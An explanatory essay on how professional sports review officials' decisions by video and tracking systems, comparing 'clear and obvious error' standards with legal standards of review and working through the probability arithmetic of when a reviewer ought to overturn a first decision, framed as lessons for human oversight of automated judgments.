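# Human review of automated judgments: lessons from video refereeing in professional sport

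## How do professional sports review their officials' decisions?

Video refereeing means checking an official's decision against recorded footage or camera measurements, usually while play is stopped. The NFL, the top league in American football, adopted its current replay rule in 1999. The US Open tennis tournament began using camera-based line reviews in 2006. Major League Baseball (MLB) in North America began video review with disputed home runs in August 2008, and international cricket was trying out player challenges that year. Association football ("football" from here on) added video officials to its laws in 2018.

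When a person can overrule a computer system's decision, someone has to settle how sure that person must be before doing so. Professional sports have worked on a similar problem in public for two decades, with written rules and recorded outcomes, though there a person usually makes the decision and video or a machine then checks it.

To compare the arrangements, we need to know who makes the first decision, which is the judgment that stands if nobody checks it, and what triggers a review, such as a player's challenge or an automatic rule. We also need to know whether the reviewer, the person or system that checks the judgment, makes the final decision or only gives advice. The last point of comparison is the intervention threshold, which is how likely or how obvious an error must be before the reviewer steps in.

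Sports also differ in whether a person or a machine makes the original decision, and in which of them reviews it. In football, video officials review the referee's decisions, while in MLB's challenge system a machine reviews the umpire's ball and strike calls. In tennis, electronic line calling makes the original decision. Only this system and a similar one in Korean baseball resemble an AI system under human oversight.

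| Arrangement | First decision | Review trigger | Last word | Standard for a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football: video assistant referee | Referee | Automatic check of match-changing incidents | Referee | Clear and obvious error, or serious missed incident |
| NFL: video replay | On-field officials | Coach's challenge; replay official or league office for scores, turnovers and late plays | League office | Clear and obvious video evidence |
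| MLB: video replay | Umpires | Manager's challenge or senior umpire | Replay official in New York | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Cricket: player review | On-field umpire | Batter or fielding captain | On-field umpire, advised by a third umpire | High degree of confidence, with a margin for close ball-tracking results |
| Tennis: challenge | Line judge or chair umpire | Player | Tracking system | Measured position of the ball |
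| MLB: ball-strike challenge | Home-plate umpire | Batter, pitcher or catcher | Tracking system | Measured position of the ball |
| Tennis: electronic line calling | Tracking system | None in normal running | Tracking system | None |
| Korea: automated balls and strikes | Tracking system | Team's query when the umpire announces a different call | Tracking system | Mismatch between the system's call and the umpire's |

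### Officials reviewing officials

The video assistant referee (VAR) is a match official who watches the game on screens in a separate room, with at least one assistant. The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes football's laws, limits the VAR to five kinds of incident in its *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*: goals, penalties, red cards, mistaken identity and, where a competition opts in, corner kicks. IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026) extended review this season to red cards that follow from a clearly wrong second yellow and to cards shown to a player on the wrong team. The VAR may review a corner kick only if the referee can correct the decision immediately, without delaying the restart. The referee alone decides ordinary yellow cards, throw-ins and most fouls away from goal.

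The referee must first make a decision as if there were no VAR. The protocol forbids waiting for the video because, according to IFAB, this would lead to indecisive refereeing and too many reviews, and would cause problems if the technology failed. The VAR then checks the footage of every incident in the main categories without being asked. If nothing looks clearly wrong, the VAR usually says nothing and play continues. IFAB calls this a "silent check". If the check finds a probable error, the VAR tells the referee, who decides whether to start a review.

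A review takes one of two forms. In a VAR-only review, the referee stays on the pitch and decides based on what the VAR describes. In an on-field review, the referee watches the footage on a pitchside monitor. The referee makes the final decision in both cases, and the VAR can only recommend. The original call changes only for a "clear and obvious error", so a merely doubtful decision stands. Reviews have no time limit because IFAB ranks accuracy above speed.

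In American football, the *Official Playing Rules of the National Football League* (2026) give the final decision on a video review to the league's head of officiating or a deputy, who normally talks to the referee first and changes the ruling only on "clear and obvious video evidence". A head coach can challenge a ruling by throwing a red flag before the next play begins. Each team has two challenges, and a third if at least one succeeds. If a challenge fails, the team loses a timeout, one of its few chances to stop the clock. Only a replay official in the stadium or the league's officiating department can start a review of a scoring play, a turnover, or any play in the last two minutes of a half or in overtime.

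Since 2021, NFL replay staff have also been able to pass certain facts to the officials on the field without a formal review, which is quicker. The NFL's *Replay Assistance Rule* expanded that help in 2025 to cover several kinds of foul. A coach who disagrees with the result can still challenge it.

Baseball's video replay, which is separate from its newer system for balls and strikes, also sends disputed calls to a central office. According to MLB's *Replay Review*, a manager can challenge a call, and the senior umpire on the field can start a review of a possible home run at any time, or of any reviewable call from the eighth inning on. The reviewers are working major-league umpires who take shifts in New York. Their decision is final, and MLB expects it within two minutes, with some exceptions.

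These reviewers can change a call, confirm it, or let it stand for lack of "clear and convincing evidence". They confirm a call when the video shows that the umpire was right, and let it stand when the video does not settle the matter. In October 2024, for example, the umpires ruled that Jazz Chisholm of the New York Yankees had stolen second base safely. ABC News' *Even with up to 24 cameras, MLB didn't have clear enough angle* reports that the replay official could not definitively determine that the fielder had tagged Chisholm in time, so the call stood without being confirmed. After a silent check in football, spectators in the stadium cannot tell whether the VAR thought the decision correct or doubtful.

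### Measurement and judgment

Some questions reviewers face are matters of measurement, such as whether the ball crossed the line or the runner's foot was on the base. Others call for judgment, such as whether a tackle was reckless. Good enough cameras can in principle settle questions of measurement, but two competent referees can watch the same tackle from the same angle and still disagree.

Football's two forms of review roughly follow this split. IFAB regards a VAR-only review as usually appropriate for facts, such as whether a foul took place inside the penalty area, and an on-field review as appropriate for matters like the force of a challenge. This makes sense because a referee can rely on a colleague for the location of a foul but has to judge the force of a tackle personally. Officials should likewise generally use slow motion only for facts and judge the intensity of a challenge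 at normal speed. However, a referee may go to the monitor even for a plain matter of fact if being seen to check will help "sell" a late, match-deciding call.

The NFL excludes many judgments from replay. Nobody can review whether a block was illegal or whether a passer threw the ball away on purpose. Where a play mixes fact and judgment, the rules try to separate them. When a forward pass is touched, for example, the NFL says that "[o]nly the fact of touching, and not intent, is reviewable". Replay staff can help officials withdraw a penalty for hitting a passer's head if the video clearly shows no contact with the head or neck, but they cannot judge how rough an actual hit was. The exceptions include ejections, which the league office can review. From 2026, its staff may also consult with the officials about ejecting a player for a flagrant act that nobody on the field penalized.

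Baseball's line between reviewable and unreviewable calls is even less consistent. Under MLB's replay rules, a reviewer may consider whether a pitch hit the batter but not whether the batter tried to get out of the way. Yet the reviewer may consider whether a runner deliberately interfered with a fielder, which is also a question about intent.

Professional sports use automation mainly for measurement. Goal-line technology shows a football referee whether the whole ball crossed the line. Semi-automated offside technology, as IFAB defines it, sends information about players' positions directly to the VAR and, in its advanced version, to the assistant referees as well. Officials must still judge some offside decisions themselves, because a player in an offside position commits an offence only by getting involved in play, and IFAB treats interference as a subjective matter. None of the sports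 described here lets a machine decide whether a tackle was reckless.

### Cricket's mixture

Cricket's Decision Review System (DRS) combines a human reviewer with a tracking machine. *Decision Review System* (2025), published by the England and Wales Cricket Board (ECB), which runs the professional game in those countries, provides for two kinds of review. In an umpire review, the on-field umpires refer a hard call to a third umpire, who has the replays. For a run-out, which depends on whether a batter reached safety before the fielders broke the wicket, the on-field umpires can leave the decision entirely to the third umpire, and a red or green light shows the result. Football forbids its referees to leave a decision to the video reviewer in this way. The ECB's procedure for a disputed catch is closer to football's. The umpire first gives a "soft signal" of out or not out, which stands if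 the replays are inconclusive.

In cricket, a batter who has been given out, or the fielding captain if the umpire has ruled not out, can request a review by making a T sign with the forearms within 15 seconds. The dressing room may not signal to the players, and the stadium screen shows no replays until the time is up, so the request has to rest on what the players saw. Each team has a limited number of requests, but under the International Cricket Council's *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)*, which covers five-day internationals, only unsuccessful reviews count towards the limit.

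The third umpire then looks for a reason to change the decision. If the third umpire doesn't have a "high degree of confidence" either way, they report that the evidence is inconclusive and the original call stands. The ECB forbids the third umpire from answering in likelihoods or probabilities, so the on-field umpire, who formally makes the final decision, never hears that a call was "70 percent wrong".

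In cricket, ball tracking matters most for leg before wicket (LBW) decisions. A batter can be out LBW if the ball hits the body when it would otherwise have gone on to hit the wicket, the three stumps behind the batter. Ball-tracking cameras measure where the ball bounced and where it struck the batter. The system then has to predict whether the ball would have hit the stumps, because the batter's body blocked the rest of its path.

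Cricket reviews place close results in a category called Umpire's Call. If the ball struck the batter with its edge inside the line of the stumps and its centre outside, for example, this part of the review upholds the on-field umpire's decision, whether it was out or not out. Two reviews with the same measurement can therefore end in opposite results.

### Machines as reviewers and as deciders

In tennis challenges, a camera system rather than a person reviewed the call. A line judge or the chair umpire called the ball in or out, and a player who disagreed could ask for the cameras' reconstruction of where it had landed. The reconstruction decided the call, however small the margin. Under the usual rules, a player lost the right to challenge after three incorrect challenges in a set.

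Baseball adopted much the same design in 2026 for its most frequent decision. When a batter does not swing, the home-plate umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area over the plate, and a ball if it did not. The Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) checks that call only on request. According to MLB's *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), the batter, pitcher or catcher requests a check by tapping a cap or helmet within about two seconds, without help from the dugout. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. MLB says that twelve cameras track the ball's position, and that the pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touched any part of the zone. A challenge takes about 15 seconds.

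Baseball's automated ball-strike system (ABS) has no equivalent of soccer's "clear and obvious" standard, so a successful challenge overturns the umpire's call however small the error. Most calls stand because players rarely challenge them. In the 2025 spring training trial, they challenged 2.6% of called pitches. MLB also delays its pitch-location data and the strike-zone graphic on broadcasts so that nobody can use them to tell a player whether to challenge. If the cameras fail to track a pitch, the umpire's call stands, which happened with four of 88,534 pitches in the trial.

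In tennis, electronic line calling makes the initial call instead of reviewing a human's. The system uses cameras to judge every ball as it lands, and a recorded voice calls "out". The men's professional tour adopted it across its tournaments in 2025, and Wimbledon dropped its line judges the same year, although the French Open kept them. Where this system is used, players have no human line call to challenge, and the chair umpire steps in when the system fails to make a call.

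Korean professional baseball automated ball and strike calls in 2024. The tracking system makes each call and sends it to the home-plate umpire's earpiece (The Korea Times, 2024), and the umpire announces it. MLB had also tested full automation, starting in an independent league in 2019, but preferred challenges, partly because fans and players wanted the game to keep a human feel.

The Korean umpire only has to announce the machine's call, but this went wrong within weeks. *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic* (Bulley, 2024) describes a weekend in April when the new system was disrupted by human error and an attempted cover-up. The league responded by giving all ten clubs an earpiece. Someone in the dugout now hears the machine's call at almost the same moment as the umpire, and according to Asia Business Daily's *Real-Time Ball Judgment Confirmation Now Possible in Baseball Dugout*, the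 team can ask for confirmation if the umpire announces something different.

That safeguard checks whether the umpire has relayed the machine's answer correctly, not whether the answer was right. The tennis umpire, too, steps in when the system fails to give an answer but has no regular duty to question the answers it does give. In both sports the machine judges first, as in AI oversight, but neither sport has a person review a working system's answer and decide whether to overrule it, as AI oversight usually does.

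## What does a "clear and obvious error" standard ask a reviewer to decide?

Like reviewers of automated judgments, football's video officials must decide whether to overrule an existing decision, although theirs was made by a referee rather than a machine. According to IFAB's *Video Assistant Referees (VARs)* (2017), the handbook for football's early trials of video review, they should ask "was the decision clearly wrong?" rather than "was the decision correct?"

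For most incidents, a reviewer would reach the same result whether looking for the correct decision or for a clear mistake. The results differ when the reviewer thinks the referee probably made a mistake but can see how another competent official might disagree. Under a "clear and obvious error" standard, the reviewer leaves that decision alone, even though a search for the correct decision would change it. IFAB knowingly accepted that such decisions would stand. It states in its handbook that it does not aim for 100% accuracy, because the stoppages would destroy the flow and emotion of the game.

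The Premier League, England's top division, calls the on-field decision the "Referee's Call". Under its guidance for the current season, this call stands unless the VAR, using "the evidence readily available", considers it a clear and obvious error (Premier League, 2026). The league adds that the VAR is "not in place to re-referee incidents".

### Two votes on one decision

After each round of matches, the Key Match Incidents Panel (KMI Panel) reviews the important decisions. The panel dates from the 2022/23 season and has five members: three former players or coaches, one representative of the Premier League and one of Pro Ref, the organisation responsible for refereeing in England. According to the Premier League, members receive video clips in advance, watch them again together, discuss them and vote on whether the on-field decision was correct. If they find it incorrect, they take a separate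 vote on whether the error was clear and obvious enough for the VAR to intervene.

Late in stoppage time in Aston Villa's match against Arsenal this season, Villa's Maatsen caught Guimaraes's standing leg in the penalty area without touching the ball. The referee gave no penalty and the VAR did not intervene. According to the Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Match Round 2 decisions* (2026), all five panel members thought the referee's decision was wrong. All five also considered the error clear and obvious, so they judged that the VAR should have intervened.

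The panel thought Maatsen should also have received a second yellow card. A VAR cannot recommend a review for a second yellow card that the referee has not shown. But if the VAR had sent the referee to the monitor for the penalty, the referee could have shown the card too (Premier League, 2026).

In the same round, Bogle of Leeds United made foot-on-foot contact with Brentford's Schade in the penalty area. Again the referee gave no penalty and the VAR did not intervene. Four of the five panel members thought Brentford should have had a penalty, but the panel voted 3:2 that the VAR was right not to intervene.

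The two results are compatible because the referee had to decide whether Bogle committed a foul, while the VAR had to decide whether the referee's decision was plainly wrong. Four members thought the referee had made a mistake but only two thought the mistake was clear, so at least two believed both that Brentford deserved a penalty and that the VAR should not have intervened. The league's figure for accuracy after VAR can be right only if decisions like this one count as correct.

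### What has to be clear

Earlier in the Villa match, the referee had given Arsenal a penalty for a foul by Maatsen on Saka. The VAR found that the foul had happened just outside the penalty area, so the penalty became a free kick. The panel backed the change 5:0 as a "factual overturn". The small margin did not matter. IFAB's protocol applies the clear and obvious test to every kind of reviewable decision, but in practice, once officials can settle a question of fact from the footage, they treat any error as clear.

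Clear footage may not settle a question about a tackle. The panel's comments on Bogle's challenge express doubt only about whether the referee's response was bad enough to need correcting, not about the contact itself. In an interview with the Premier League, the former referee Howard Webb defended the idea of "Referee's Call", arguing that some incidents split opinion and "the real world is not always correct or incorrect".

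The major American leagues use similar adjectives, but mostly to describe the evidence rather than the error. Besides baseball's "clear and convincing evidence", *Standards of Review in Law and Sports* (Calandrillo and Davison, 2017) lists "clear and conclusive evidence" in basketball and an unofficial requirement in ice hockey that the video clearly show something different from the call. The NFL required "indisputable visual evidence" until 2016, when it adopted its present "clear and obvious" wording. Calandrillo and Davison saw no sign that anything but the wording had changed.

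An NFL reviewer can reverse a call over even a small error if the video plainly shows it, such as a player's toe just touching the sideline. Since the NFL keeps most judgment calls out of replay, its reviewers' doubts are mainly about what the cameras caught. A football VAR may be sure of what the cameras caught and still have to leave a decision alone because any error was not clear and obvious.

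In cricket's "Umpire's Call", the measurement alone determines whether the umpire's decision stands, whereas the Premier League's "Referee's Call" depends on the VAR's opinion of how bad the decision was. Cricket's review process is more like football's when the third umpire has to interpret replays.

Some officials also treat the length of a review as evidence. This summer UEFA, European football's governing body, called for fewer long on-field reviews, arguing that a long check often indicates that the original decision was not clearly wrong (beIN SPORTS, *UEFA Tightens VAR Guidelines to Reduce Match Interruptions*). This inference is reasonable when the VAR has watched a tackle from every useful angle and still cannot decide. It is weaker when the VAR spent the time finding the right angle, because an error can be hard to find but obvious once found. UEFA's statement, quoted by Hiru News,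 also explained "clear and obvious" as "blatantly incorrect", which sounds stricter than the "clearly wrong" of IFAB's original handbook.

### How appeal courts handle the same problem

An appeal court also has to decide how much respect to give an earlier decision, and lawyers call the rule for this a standard of review. In *Comparative Procedure on a Sunday Afternoon*, Oldfather and Fernholz treat the NFL's replay rule as one. American courts use several such standards, depending on the kind of decision under appeal.

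| Standard | Where it applies | What the reviewer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh review (*de novo*) | Appeals on questions of law | What the right answer is |
| Clear error | Appeals on a trial court's findings of fact | Whether the court is firmly convinced that there was a mistake |
| Abuse of discretion | Appeals on procedural rulings, such as what evidence to admit | Whether the ruling was within the range of permissible decisions |
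| Clear and obvious error | Football | Whether the referee was clearly wrong |
| Clear and obvious visual evidence | NFL | Whether the video plainly shows that the ruling was wrong |
| Umpire's Call | Ball tracking in cricket | Whether the measurement falls in the band where the umpire's decision stands |

Football's wording most resembles the legal standard of "clear error". Under that standard, as Calandrillo and Davison explain, an appeal court cannot reverse a finding of fact merely because it would have decided the case differently. The court must have a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed".

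For tackles, though, the VAR's task is closer to reviewing for abuse of discretion, where the appeal court accepts that a judge could properly have decided either way. The panel's language sometimes suggests this. When Villa's McGinn challenged Brighton's Osman in the opening round, the panel voted 4:1 that the referee should have given a penalty and 3:2 that the error was not clear and obvious. According to the Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Panel Matchweek 1* (2026), most members "preferred the outcome to be a penalty". The panel recorded the referee's decision as incorrect, although preferring one outcome does not quite mean that the other was a mistake.

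Appeal courts' reasons for deferring to trial judges do not transfer easily to sport. Appeal judges defer on facts because the trial judge watched the witnesses and they did not. They review questions of law afresh because they have more time than a trial judge and can work through the problem together. A replay official can normally watch the play in slow motion and from more angles than the official on the field had, so the courts' main reason for deferring on facts mostly does not apply. Ilya Somin compared the two kinds of appeal in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why Instant Replay Should be Like de novo Appellate Review* and argued that replay should work like fresh review.

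Courts now face this problem too, because trials increasingly include recordings that appeal judges can watch. Sabatino (2024), a New Jersey appeal judge, writes that the usual deference may be inappropriate when a recording clearly contradicts a trial court's findings. But judges can disagree strongly about what a recording shows, and Sabatino (2026) describes recorded evidence as "often in the eye of the beholder". Barry (2015), in *Snap Judgment*, questions whether appeal judges should have unlimited freedom to reinterpret video, which may need as much context as a witness's manner in court. In refereeing, these cautions apply much more to judging the force of a tackle than to judging the position of a foot.

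### Reasons for leaving a decision alone

The legal theorist Mitchell Berman reviewed the usual defences of the NFL's standard in Slate in December 2009 and found none very convincing. He started from the ordinary rule in civil trials, that the jury accepts whichever account is more likely to be true, which on reasonable assumptions produces the fewest mistakes. Criminal courts demand much stronger proof because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Berman saw no comparable reason in sport to think that wrongly changing a call is much worse than wrongly keeping it.

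One defence of the standard is that the official on the field had the better view. Berman accepted that this is sometimes true but thought that the replay official usually sees more. Even when the official on the field did see better, the standard need not be higher, because a reviewer can give the original call extra weight as evidence if the official was close and had a clear line of sight. A reviewer who still thinks the call was probably wrong has already taken the official's better view into account. Football also lets the referee watch the replay, which combines the views from the pitch and the cameras.

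Finality is a stronger argument in law than in sport. Calandrillo and Davison quote Justice Louis Brandeis's view that it usually matters more that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right". People arrange their affairs around settled law, but little depends on a penalty decision in the minute before play restarts. Football protects finality mainly through a separate rule that stops the referee from changing most decisions after the restart, so it doesn't need a high threshold for that purpose.

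One version of the finality argument concerns spectators. Purple Motes' *sports rules for reviewing audio-visual evidence* (2011) argues that, except for obvious blunders, a wrong reversal spoils the entertainment more than a wrong call that stands, because the excitement is in the moment and people feel a loss more strongly than a gain. If spectators do react this way, that would justify some deference. But supporters who have watched the replay at home may resent the uncorrected mistake more.

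A more practical argument for the standard is that it limits delay. Berman thought fresh review would add little delay in the NFL, because the league limits the number of challenges and had shown that it would not let replay slow the game much. Football's automatic checks have no such limit, so a lower threshold would probably send referees to the monitor more often. The argument therefore has some force in football, but it fits poorly with IFAB's insistence that accuracy matters more than speed. A competition could also save time by reviewing fewer kinds of incident or by limiting how long a review lasts.

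Another argument for deference concerns the official's authority. Oldfather and Fernholz suggest that deference may prevent ill feeling among officials and spare referees the fear that any call could be reversed. IFAB similarly wanted the referee, not the VAR, to remain the key official. Berman replied that viewers can already see the mistakes on television, and that a standard too strict for officials to follow consistently may damage their reputation more than the original errors. His reply is strongest when the replay settles the matter. When experts would disagree about the call, a reversal replaces one person's opinion with another's, and the players have little reason to prefer the second.

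One objection to this standard is that officials knowingly leave mistakes in place. Calandrillo and Davison point out that officials need very strong evidence to change a call but none to keep it. Their example is Super Bowl 50, the NFL's championship game in 2016, when officials ruled a Carolina pass incomplete and upheld the ruling on review. Both television announcers and a former official working as an expert thought the receiver had caught the ball. Two plays later, Denver knocked the ball away from Carolina's quarterback. In association football, GOAL describes a similar case from last season, when Chelsea's Reece James pulled back a Newcastle player in the penalty area. The KMI Panel decided that the referee was wrong to refuse a penalty but that the VAR was right not to intervene.

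The objection is more serious when we can be surer that there was a mistake. It can be hard to see whether a receiver caught a ball, but the rules aim at a single answer. The panel split 4:1 on whether Bogle's contact deserved a penalty. In the first two rounds of this season, the panel thought that three reviewable decisions were wrong but that the VAR should leave them alone, and in each case at least one member defended the referee.

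Deference to the original call is therefore easier to justify when competent judges disagree about what the rules require than when the video answers a question of fact. Association football roughly follows this pattern. The NFL does nearly the opposite, applying its high standard for overturning a call to factual questions and excluding most judgment calls from review.

People in English football seem to accept the standard's high bar in general, though they may feel differently when their own team is not given a particular penalty. According to the Kildare Nationalist's *Premier League referees to place greater emphasis on holding in penalty area*, 83% of those surveyed in 2025, including players, managers, directors and supporters, wanted to keep the high bar for the following season.

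### Can officials apply the words consistently?

The Premier League claims that a high threshold makes VAR more consistent. This may be true if fewer incidents fall near the line between doubtful and clearly wrong than near the line between right and wrong. But VARs still have to agree on where "clearly wrong" begins, and the standard preserves differences between referees. In Liverpool's match against Nottingham Forest, the referee gave a penalty for a challenge by Liverpool's goalkeeper, Alisson. The panel voted 3:2 that this was a mistake, but 5:0 that it was not a clear and obvious one. If the referee had refused the penalty, the VAR would presumably have left that decision alone too. The same challenge can therefore lead to opposite results in different matches, even if the VAR applies the standard correctly in both.

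Video officials showed signs of applying the standard inconsistently as early as the 2018 World Cup, the first with VAR. Halfway through the tournament, The Economist's *VAR increases refereeing accuracy, but not the total penalty count* called "clear and obvious error" a "vague instruction". Officials had often intervened when attackers were tripped in the penalty area but not when they were held by the shirt or arm, although holding can also be a foul. The phrase did not specify whether the same threshold should apply to both.

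Stricter wording does not solve the problem. Taken literally, "indisputable" evidence is more than a criminal court needs to convict (Dorf on Law, *The Evidentiary Threshold for Instant Replay Reversal is Too High*, 2015). Yet Guggenheim, in an essay on the replay system that the NFL introduced in 1999, argued that referees had reversed far more calls than the standard allowed. Oldfather and Fernholz report that replay officials under the league's previous system, which also required "indisputable" evidence, still reversed several correct calls.

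Trained judges also interpret such phrases differently. Calandrillo and Davison describe an American judge who asked colleagues what percentage of certainty "beyond a reasonable doubt" represented. The answers ranged from 76% to 95%. If judges differ this much over a phrase central to criminal law, VARs are unlikely to share an exact understanding of "clear and obvious" without help.

The Premier League has tried to provide that help through definitions and examples. For this season it has told referees and VARs to penalise clear holding that either affects an opponent's ability to play the ball or has no place in football. Its guidance lists signs of this, such as a defender using both arms or watching only the opponent. Two officials can compare what they saw against these signs. A percentage would not give them anything so specific, because a VAR who is "80% sure" of a foul still needs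 to know what counts as one.

The panel's votes are the closest thing to public evidence on whether people can apply the standard consistently. In the first two rounds, the panel found five errors of judgment that the VAR had the power to correct. Members unanimously agreed that two of these decisions were wrong and that both errors were clear and obvious. They split over whether the other three were wrong, and decided that none of those errors met the threshold. This suggests that "clear and obvious" could workably mean that no competent colleague would defend the decision.

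Five cases are too few to establish that. The members also discuss each incident before they vote, which probably makes them agree more than they would alone, but they still split 3:2 in both the Bogle and McGinn cases over whether the VAR should have intervened. A better test would show the same clips to several VARs separately and compare their answers.

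## How sure should a reviewer be before overturning a decision?

Phrases such as "clear and obvious" don't specify a number for how sure a reviewer must be, and the arguments for a high threshold don't establish how high it should be. A short calculation shows what would justify a given threshold.

Let p be the probability that the first decision is wrong. Correcting an error brings a gain, B, and reversing a correct decision does harm, H. Every reversal, right or wrong, may also carry a cost of its own, C, such as replaying a point. The reviewer should overturn the decision when the expected gain is larger than the expected harm plus the cost:

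pB > (1 − p)H + C

Collecting the terms in p gives the intervention threshold:

p > (H + C) / (B + H)

Suppose correcting an error does as much good as a false reversal does harm, so B and H both equal 1. If the act of reversing a decision does no harm in itself, the bar is 0.5 and the reviewer should choose the likelier answer. If every reversal, right or wrong, does an additional 0.6 of harm, the bar rises to 0.8. If that additional harm equals the value of a correction, the bar reaches 1 and the reviewer should leave every decision alone.

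A bar far above 0.5 is therefore justified only if reversal itself does harm or if false reversals do more harm than missed errors. Criminal law relies on the second reason. Berman's Slate article cites the 18th-century jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes H ten times B and puts the bar at about 91%.

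Berman saw no such imbalance in sport, but the NFL's history gives some support for treating false reversals as worse than missed errors. The owners dropped the league's first replay system in 1992 after complaints that it was arbitrary and cumbersome, and Oldfather and Fernholz call its reversals of correct decisions its most damning problem. But missed errors hurt the league too, and the owners brought replay back in 1999 after a season of embarrassing errors that nobody could correct. A league that thought a false reversal three times as harmful as a missed error would set the bar at 75%.

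*Optimal Real-Time Review Standards* (Mungan, 2025) assumes that in football the two harms are equal, because whatever one team unjustly gains the other unjustly loses. On that assumption, only the disruption from stopping play can push the bar above 50%. The bar should also fall as the stakes rise. Suppose a defender blocks a shot, possibly with a hand, and the defender's team scores at the other end before play stops. A wrong decision would then affect a goal as well as a penalty, but stopping play would be no more disruptive than before. If the stakes double and the disruption stays at 0.6, the bar drops from 80% to 65%. Mungan notes that some supporters may expect the opposite.

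The problems a reversal causes can also depend on the original decision. In tennis challenges, as Almog, Gauriot and colleagues explain in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2026), changing a call from "in" to "out" normally settles the point, but changing it from "out" to "in" does not, because the original call has already stopped the rally. The chair umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that ruling too. In tennis the cameras decide either way, but a human reviewer using the formula would need to be more certain before reversing an "out" call.

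### How the first official's record affects the answer

The value of p depends on more than how convincing the footage looks. It also depends on how often the first official is wrong.

Suppose 80 of 1,000 decisions (8%) are wrong, and a reviewer flags 90% of the wrong decisions but also 10% of the correct ones. The reviewer then flags 72 wrong decisions and 92 correct ones, so only 44% of flagged decisions are wrong. Even if the threshold for overturning a decision is a 50% chance that it is wrong, the reviewer should not overturn one on the flag alone. If the reviewer flags only 1% of the correct decisions, 89% of flagged decisions are wrong, which exceeds even an 80% threshold.

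The error rate must come from decisions like the one under review. Before tennis had challenges, officials got 8% to 9% of calls wrong when the ball landed between 20 and 100 mm from the line, and about a third wrong when it landed within 20 mm, according to Almog and colleagues. If the first reviewer in the example flagged a call, the chance that it was wrong would be 44% at the lower error rate and about 82% at the higher one.

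The way cases reach the reviewer also matters, because players try to challenge calls that look wrong. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that slightly more than half of the ball and strike calls challenged in the 2026 baseball season up to late August were wrong by the cameras' measurement. A human reviewing those calls would have had to start from roughly even odds that each call was wrong, however accurate umpires are in general.

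The arithmetic is exact if the 90% and 10% describe how the reviewer handles this official's own errors and correct decisions. If they come from a separate test of the reviewer, combining them with the official's record assumes that the two people's errors are independent, meaning that, given what really happened, the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong when the official was wrong. This assumption often fails because a hidden hand or a slight deflection can fool both. If the reviewer catches only 60% of this official's errors and still flags 10% of the correct decisions, a flagged decision is wrong 34% of the time instead of 44%.

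Combining the opinions of two judges who rely on the same evidence can also produce false confidence. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule that combines an image classifier's probabilities with a person's record of right and wrong answers. The rule assumes that the person and the classifier judge independently, so when both see the same picture, it tends to count some of the evidence twice and produce overconfident estimates.

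One test of the rule used nearly 29,000 human classifications of photographs. The classifier whose stated confidence best matched its accuracy never produced the best result when combined with the human judgments. A second test used images of skin lesions, but the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. In that test, the best-matched classifier did produce the best combined result, because the person and the classifier had different information. A replay from a new angle should likewise add more than a second look from the referee's own position.

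### Counting the official's accuracy twice

A high bar can involve a different kind of double counting. If an official is right 92% of the time, the odds that a decision is right start at 11.5 to 1. For an error to be more likely than not, the footage must be more than 11.5 times as likely if the decision was wrong as if it was right. In the example, a flag from the first reviewer multiplies the odds of an error by 9, which is not enough, while a flag from the second multiplies them by 90, which is.

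A reviewer who takes the official's record into account therefore already demands strong evidence. Suppose the league then raises the bar from 50% to 80% because officials are usually right. The footage must now be 46 times as likely if the call was wrong than if it was right, four times the previous requirement, even though the calculation already accounted for the officials' accuracy. The league could still justify the 80% bar by the harm that reversals cause.

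A high bar makes more sense for reviewers who judge the footage alone and ignore the official's record. Starting from even odds, such a reviewer would have to be 92% sure from the footage before the decision was more likely wrong than right once the official's record was taken into account. "Clear and obvious" may work partly as a rough allowance for that record. But a single allowance cannot suit every kind of decision. For the closest tennis calls, where officials were wrong about a third of the time, being 67% sure from the footage would be enough.

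### Stricter reviewers and better reviewers

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, distinguishes a judge's criterion from their sensitivity. The criterion is where the judge draws the line between two answers, and sensitivity is how well the judge can tell the two kinds of case apart. A change in error rates can come from a change in either or both. As Lee and colleagues explain, an umpire may become less willing to call a borderline pitch a strike without getting any better at seeing where it went.

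Changing the intervention threshold moves only the reviewer's criterion. The table continues the example of 1,000 decisions with 80 errors and assumes that the reviewer overturns every flagged decision. The stricter reviewer has the same sensitivity as the lenient one, under the standard model in which the evidence for correct decisions and the evidence for errors follow bell curves of the same width.

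| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Share of reversals that are right | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 72 | 92 | 44% | 100 |
| Stricter, same sensitivity | 47 | 9 | 84% | 42 |
| Higher sensitivity | 72 | 9 | 89% | 17 |

The lenient reviewer leaves more wrong decisions than there were before the review. A stricter reviewer avoids this but misses 33 errors instead of 8. A reviewer needs better sensitivity to catch most errors without reversing many correct decisions.

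The right camera angle may be enough to improve a reviewer's sensitivity. Late in the 2015 American college basketball final, officials ruled that a Wisconsin player had last touched a ball that went out of play. They watched the replay, could not tell who had touched it last, and let the call stand. According to Michael Dorf, writing on Dorf on Law, television viewers saw from another angle that it was a Duke player, but the officials' replay did not include that angle. A lower bar for overturning calls would have helped the officials little with the footage they had.

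### Deciding to look and deciding to overturn

The chance of error that justifies looking at a decision is much lower than the chance that justifies overturning it. The higher-sensitivity reviewer in the table catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions. If B and H are both 1, and we subtract 0.1 for each look and nothing for a reversal, then looking is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds about 12%. Overturning still requires more than 50%. A player with a limited number of challenges must also consider what the challenge might be worth later.

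Medicine has long separated these choices. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived one threshold for testing a patient and another for treating without a test. The doctor does neither if disease is unlikely enough, and treats at once if it is likely enough. Testing is worth the risk only in between, where the result could change what the doctor does.

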